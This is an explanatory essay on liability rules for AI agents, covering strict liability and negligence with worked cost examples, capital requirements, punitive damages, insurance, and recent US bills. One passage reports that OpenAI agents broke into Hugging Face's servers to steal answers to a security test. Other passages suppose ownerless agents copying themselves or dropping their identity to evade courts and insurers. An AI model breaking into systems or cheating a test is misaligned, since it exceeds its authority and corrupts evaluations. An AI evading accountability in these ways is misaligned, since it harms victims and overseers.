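Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its agent causes to strangers but doesn't compensate it for helping them. For example, if an agent testing widely used software finds a flaw, the repair protects many people who never paid for the test.

| Test | Worth to customer | Worth to others | Net value to society | Sold under negligence? | Sold under strict liability? |
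|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor private program | $200 | $0 | −$100 | Yes | No |
| Widely used program | $200 | $250 | $150 | Yes | No |
| Important private program | $400 | $0 | $100 | Yes | Yes |

Strict liability deters the company from running the second test, even though the test would do more good than harm. This overdeterrence occurs even without false positives or excessive damages. A negligence rule allows the second test, but only because it lets the company ignore the remaining harm. It also allows the wasteful first test. A public bounty of $250 for flaws in widely used software would make the second test profitable under strict liability without weakening the incentive to supervise.

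Developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, face a more extreme version of this problem. Anyone can then run the model without paying, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm could lose money on a release that did far more good than harm. But the developer could not supervise or withdraw the copies, so strict liability would prevent some harmful releases as well.

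### Companies that cannot pay

Limited assets produce the opposite error. If the testing company has only $100,000, strict liability costs it an average of $50 for each unsupervised test and $20 for each supervised one. Supervision would save the company $30 per test but cost $100, so it leaves the tests unsupervised. It then sells them for as little as $50 each, although each test does an average of $500 of harm.

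In this example, strict liability makes supervision worthwhile only for a company with at least $333,000 in assets. Under negligence, $200,000 is enough, because supervising the agent removes the company's liability instead of just reducing it. A switch to strict liability could therefore make a company with $250,000 in assets less careful. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists inability to pay among the factors that determine whether liability or direct regulation works better.

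A capital requirement makes companies hold enough money to pay damages. If setting aside $1 million cost 5% a year, the requirement would cost each company $50,000 a year. That adds $50 to the cost of each test for a company that sells 1,000 tests a year, but $500 for one that sells 100. The rule would make the larger company more careful and probably put the smaller one out of business.

### Capital for agents without an owner

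In their August 2026 essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson apply the idea to agents themselves. They consider agents whose actions nobody can trace to an accountable person or company. The creator may have died, for instance, or the legal owner may be a shell company with no assets. Cowen and Pearson ask whether such agents would behave better if required to hold money that a court could seize. They call this an exploratory test and not a recommendation.

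The threat works only if the agent keeps a single identity, needs money, and holds it where a court can reach it. Software can slash a deposit it already controls, but a court first has to find the agent and its assets. An agent could copy itself or act through several legal identities. Cowen and Pearson therefore suggest registering agents. Sellers of computing power would refuse to serve unregistered agents, and anyone who dealt with one might become liable for what it does.

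They see several ways the requirement could discourage useful activity. Collateral ties up money, as the deposits of AI services do. A high requirement would act as a tax and drive activity elsewhere, much as an 80% capital requirement for US banks would shift lending to less regulated firms. An agent might also become less creative to avoid breaking a rule by accident. They prefer fines to the threat of shutdown because an agent that already expects to be shut down has no reason to avoid further violations (the problem of marginal deterrence).

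In a reply, James Broughel points out that "compliance costs fall only on the compliant", while agents with private hardware or stolen credentials can escape. Suppose that posting capital costs each of 900 lawful agents $50 a year and that another 100 agents evade the rule. To justify its cost, the rule has to prevent more than $45,000 of harm a year, and nearly all of that harm would have to come from agents that already mostly obeyed the law. Broughel would judge the idea by whether it improves behaviour at the margin, and does not consider evasion a reason to reject it, because every regulation has the same weakness.

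Enforcement through intermediaries has harmed lawful businesses before. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pressured banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other legal businesses. By Broughel's account, the department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging the damage to legitimate firms. Broughel blames the choice of targets rather than the method, and thinks a small fee on every agent transaction could discourage mass abuse. But because the fee would depend on volume rather than harm, it would also burden a legitimate agent that makes millions of small transactions.

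Capital requirements for agents remain hypothetical because AI agents cannot legally own assets. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents own companies, while lawmakers in several US states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such a catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system caused a smaller harm linked to that risk, a court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

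As a simplified example, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. The developer could never pay $1 trillion, but if the model is also likely to cause two near misses, punitive damages of $50 million for each would bring the expected payment to $100 million.

The result depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If the court put the risk at 1 in 1,000, the developer would expect to pay $1 billion and would abandon a model worth $300 million, even though the correct charge of $100 million would have left a gain of $200 million. If the estimate were ten times too low, the developer would pay only a tenth of what it should. Both sides in a lawsuit would also have strong reasons to distort the estimate.

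Developers might also prevent near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the example, a filter that stopped one of the two near misses would save $50 million even if the larger risk stayed the same. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would base the damages largely on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. In a post for LawAI, a legal research organisation, Weil adds that the method works poorly for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. It also cannot make a developer pay for provoking its rivals into racing less cautiously.

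Some critics expect ordinary liability to discourage useful agents even without punitive damages. *Where We Are Headed*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the hypothetical example of a struggling business that buys an AI sales agent from a startup and tells the agent to be more aggressive. The agent goes too far in a small fraction of tens of thousands of conversations. According to the essay, courts might eventually define "reasonable care" clearly enough to protect everyone except the worst offenders, but lawsuits probably don't work that way in practice. If so, uncertainty about the legal boundaries can lead companies to take too much care.

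A reply published by Hyperdimensional points out that someone has to bear the loss. If a careless developer does not pay, the loss falls on an injured person who never agreed to the risk. This is a strong argument for at least a negligence rule, but a weaker one for strict liability, under which a developer may have to pay despite having done nothing wrong.

Weil's framework also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Weil was still presenting it as a proposal in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

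### The SAFE AI Act and other bills

Three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. By 4 December the bill was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

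The focus on third parties makes economic sense because they can't influence sales the way customers can. In Shavell's model, customers who understand a product's risks treat them as part of its price and buy less of it.

The effect on useful deployment depends largely on whether a careful developer would still have to pay. If so, the provision is a form of strict liability and could prevent work with large benefits for others, such as the security test. If taking care is a defence, the provision is a negligence rule. If only developers are liable, the businesses that deploy agents could also become less careful about the permissions they grant.

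Other proposals divide responsibility differently:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Criminal penalties can deter people whose company could not pay damages, but nobody can insure against prison. Cautious managers might therefore avoid even lawful security testing.
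- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill would not change liability for smaller accidents.

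### Are present penalties too weak?

Supporters of new liability laws argue that AI companies have too little reason to prevent harm. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, several senators from both parties said civil and criminal liability would make companies work harder to stop attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for binding standards.

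The economic model supports multiplying damages if victims rarely win them. Suppose victims of the security-testing agent recover their losses in only one case in four. Under strict liability, supervising the agent then saves the company $75 per test in expected damages but costs $100, so even a wealthy company won't do it. Multiplying damages by four would correct this without overdeterring anyone, provided courts seldom blamed the wrong company.

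Many victims would probably fail in court. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a court first has to establish which AI caused the harm, which is hard because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs may not help, because it applies only if the employee broke a legal duty. LawAI explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* why this is an obstacle when the "employee" is software. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules.

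Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is less worried about gaps in the law and disputes the claim that AI's unpredictability makes it impossible to prove causation. Some cases are also simple. Cowen and Pearson note that OpenAI would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit after its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 to steal the answers to a security test. Existing law did not prevent the attack, but one incident is not enough to show that penalties are too low, because some accidents happen even when companies take the right amount of care.

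### Has liability reduced useful deployment?

No published study appears to have measured whether liability for AI agents reduces useful deployment, research or open release. There has been little to measure, because the main proposals are still bills and drafts. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so their effects would provide little evidence about the effects of paying damages.

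Most claims on both sides of the liability debate are predictions. A company that warns it would withhold a model has an interest in avoiding liability, and it may release the model anyway. The Future of Life Institute likewise predicts that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. NTIA, a US government agency, asks in *Liability Rules and Standards* how liability rules can avoid stifling genuine research, but the question is not evidence that they have stifled it.

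The studies of defensive medicine show that liability can produce excessive care. The effect on AI could be larger or take a different form, because a developer can cancel a product more easily than a hospital can stop treating patients.

Better evidence may come if states adopt liability laws at different times. Researchers could compare which features the same developer offers in each state, and whether incidents became rarer where it offered fewer. This comparison would not work for open models, because published weights are available everywhere at once. For those, researchers could compare developers with many users in the affected states against developers with few, before and after the law. They would also have to allow for releases that developers withheld for safety or commercial reasons.

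### Insurance, caps and safe harbours

Several remedies could protect useful activity from large damages, but each can weaken an incentive to prevent harm.

Insurance lets a small company cover a large loss without holding the full amount. If the insurer can check whether the testing company supervises its agent, a fair premium is $200 per supervised test and $500 per unsupervised one, so the company supervises. If the insurer cannot check, it must charge one price for both. The company then stops supervising, and the premium rises to $500. This is moral hazard, in which insurance makes people less careful. Here it also reduces useful work, because a test worth $400 no longer covers its premium. Making the company pay the first $400,000 of each claim would restore the incentive to supervise, but only for companies that have that much money.

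Cowen and Pearson add that an agent without an owner might abandon its identity after a claim and buy new cover with a clean record. Catastrophic risks are also hard to insure because insurers have little past experience to base a premium on. *Foom Liability* proposes that the most ambitious AI companies carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought liability for AI that rapidly becomes powerful would amount to a near-total ban, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a likely ban or pause.

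A cap on damages has much the same effect as limited assets. Under strict liability, a cap of $250,000 would make even a wealthy testing company stop supervising, because supervision would cost more than the $75 per test it saved in damages. A cap of $400,000 would preserve supervision and lower the company's total cost per test from $300 to $180. The company would then sell both the valuable test of widely used software and the minor test that does more harm than good.

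Safe harbours protect companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. The RISE Act, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, offered developers a shield from liability in return for information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). If disclosure were the only condition, a company could publish accurate documents, provide no supervision and still avoid liability. If supervision were also a condition, the shield would work like a negligence rule with a clear standard. That would remove the excessive caution that vague standards can cause, but the company would still ignore any harm that supervision didn't prevent.

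A compliance defence lets a company avoid liability by showing that it followed the applicable regulations. This weakens its incentive to deal with dangers that regulators have not yet noticed, which is a serious drawback when developers know more about their models than regulators do. A court could instead treat good records as evidence of care without making them a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. Lawmakers could also exempt compliant companies from punitive damages while still requiring them to compensate victims, but those companies would then have less reason to prevent the catastrophes that Weil's punitive damages are meant to deter.
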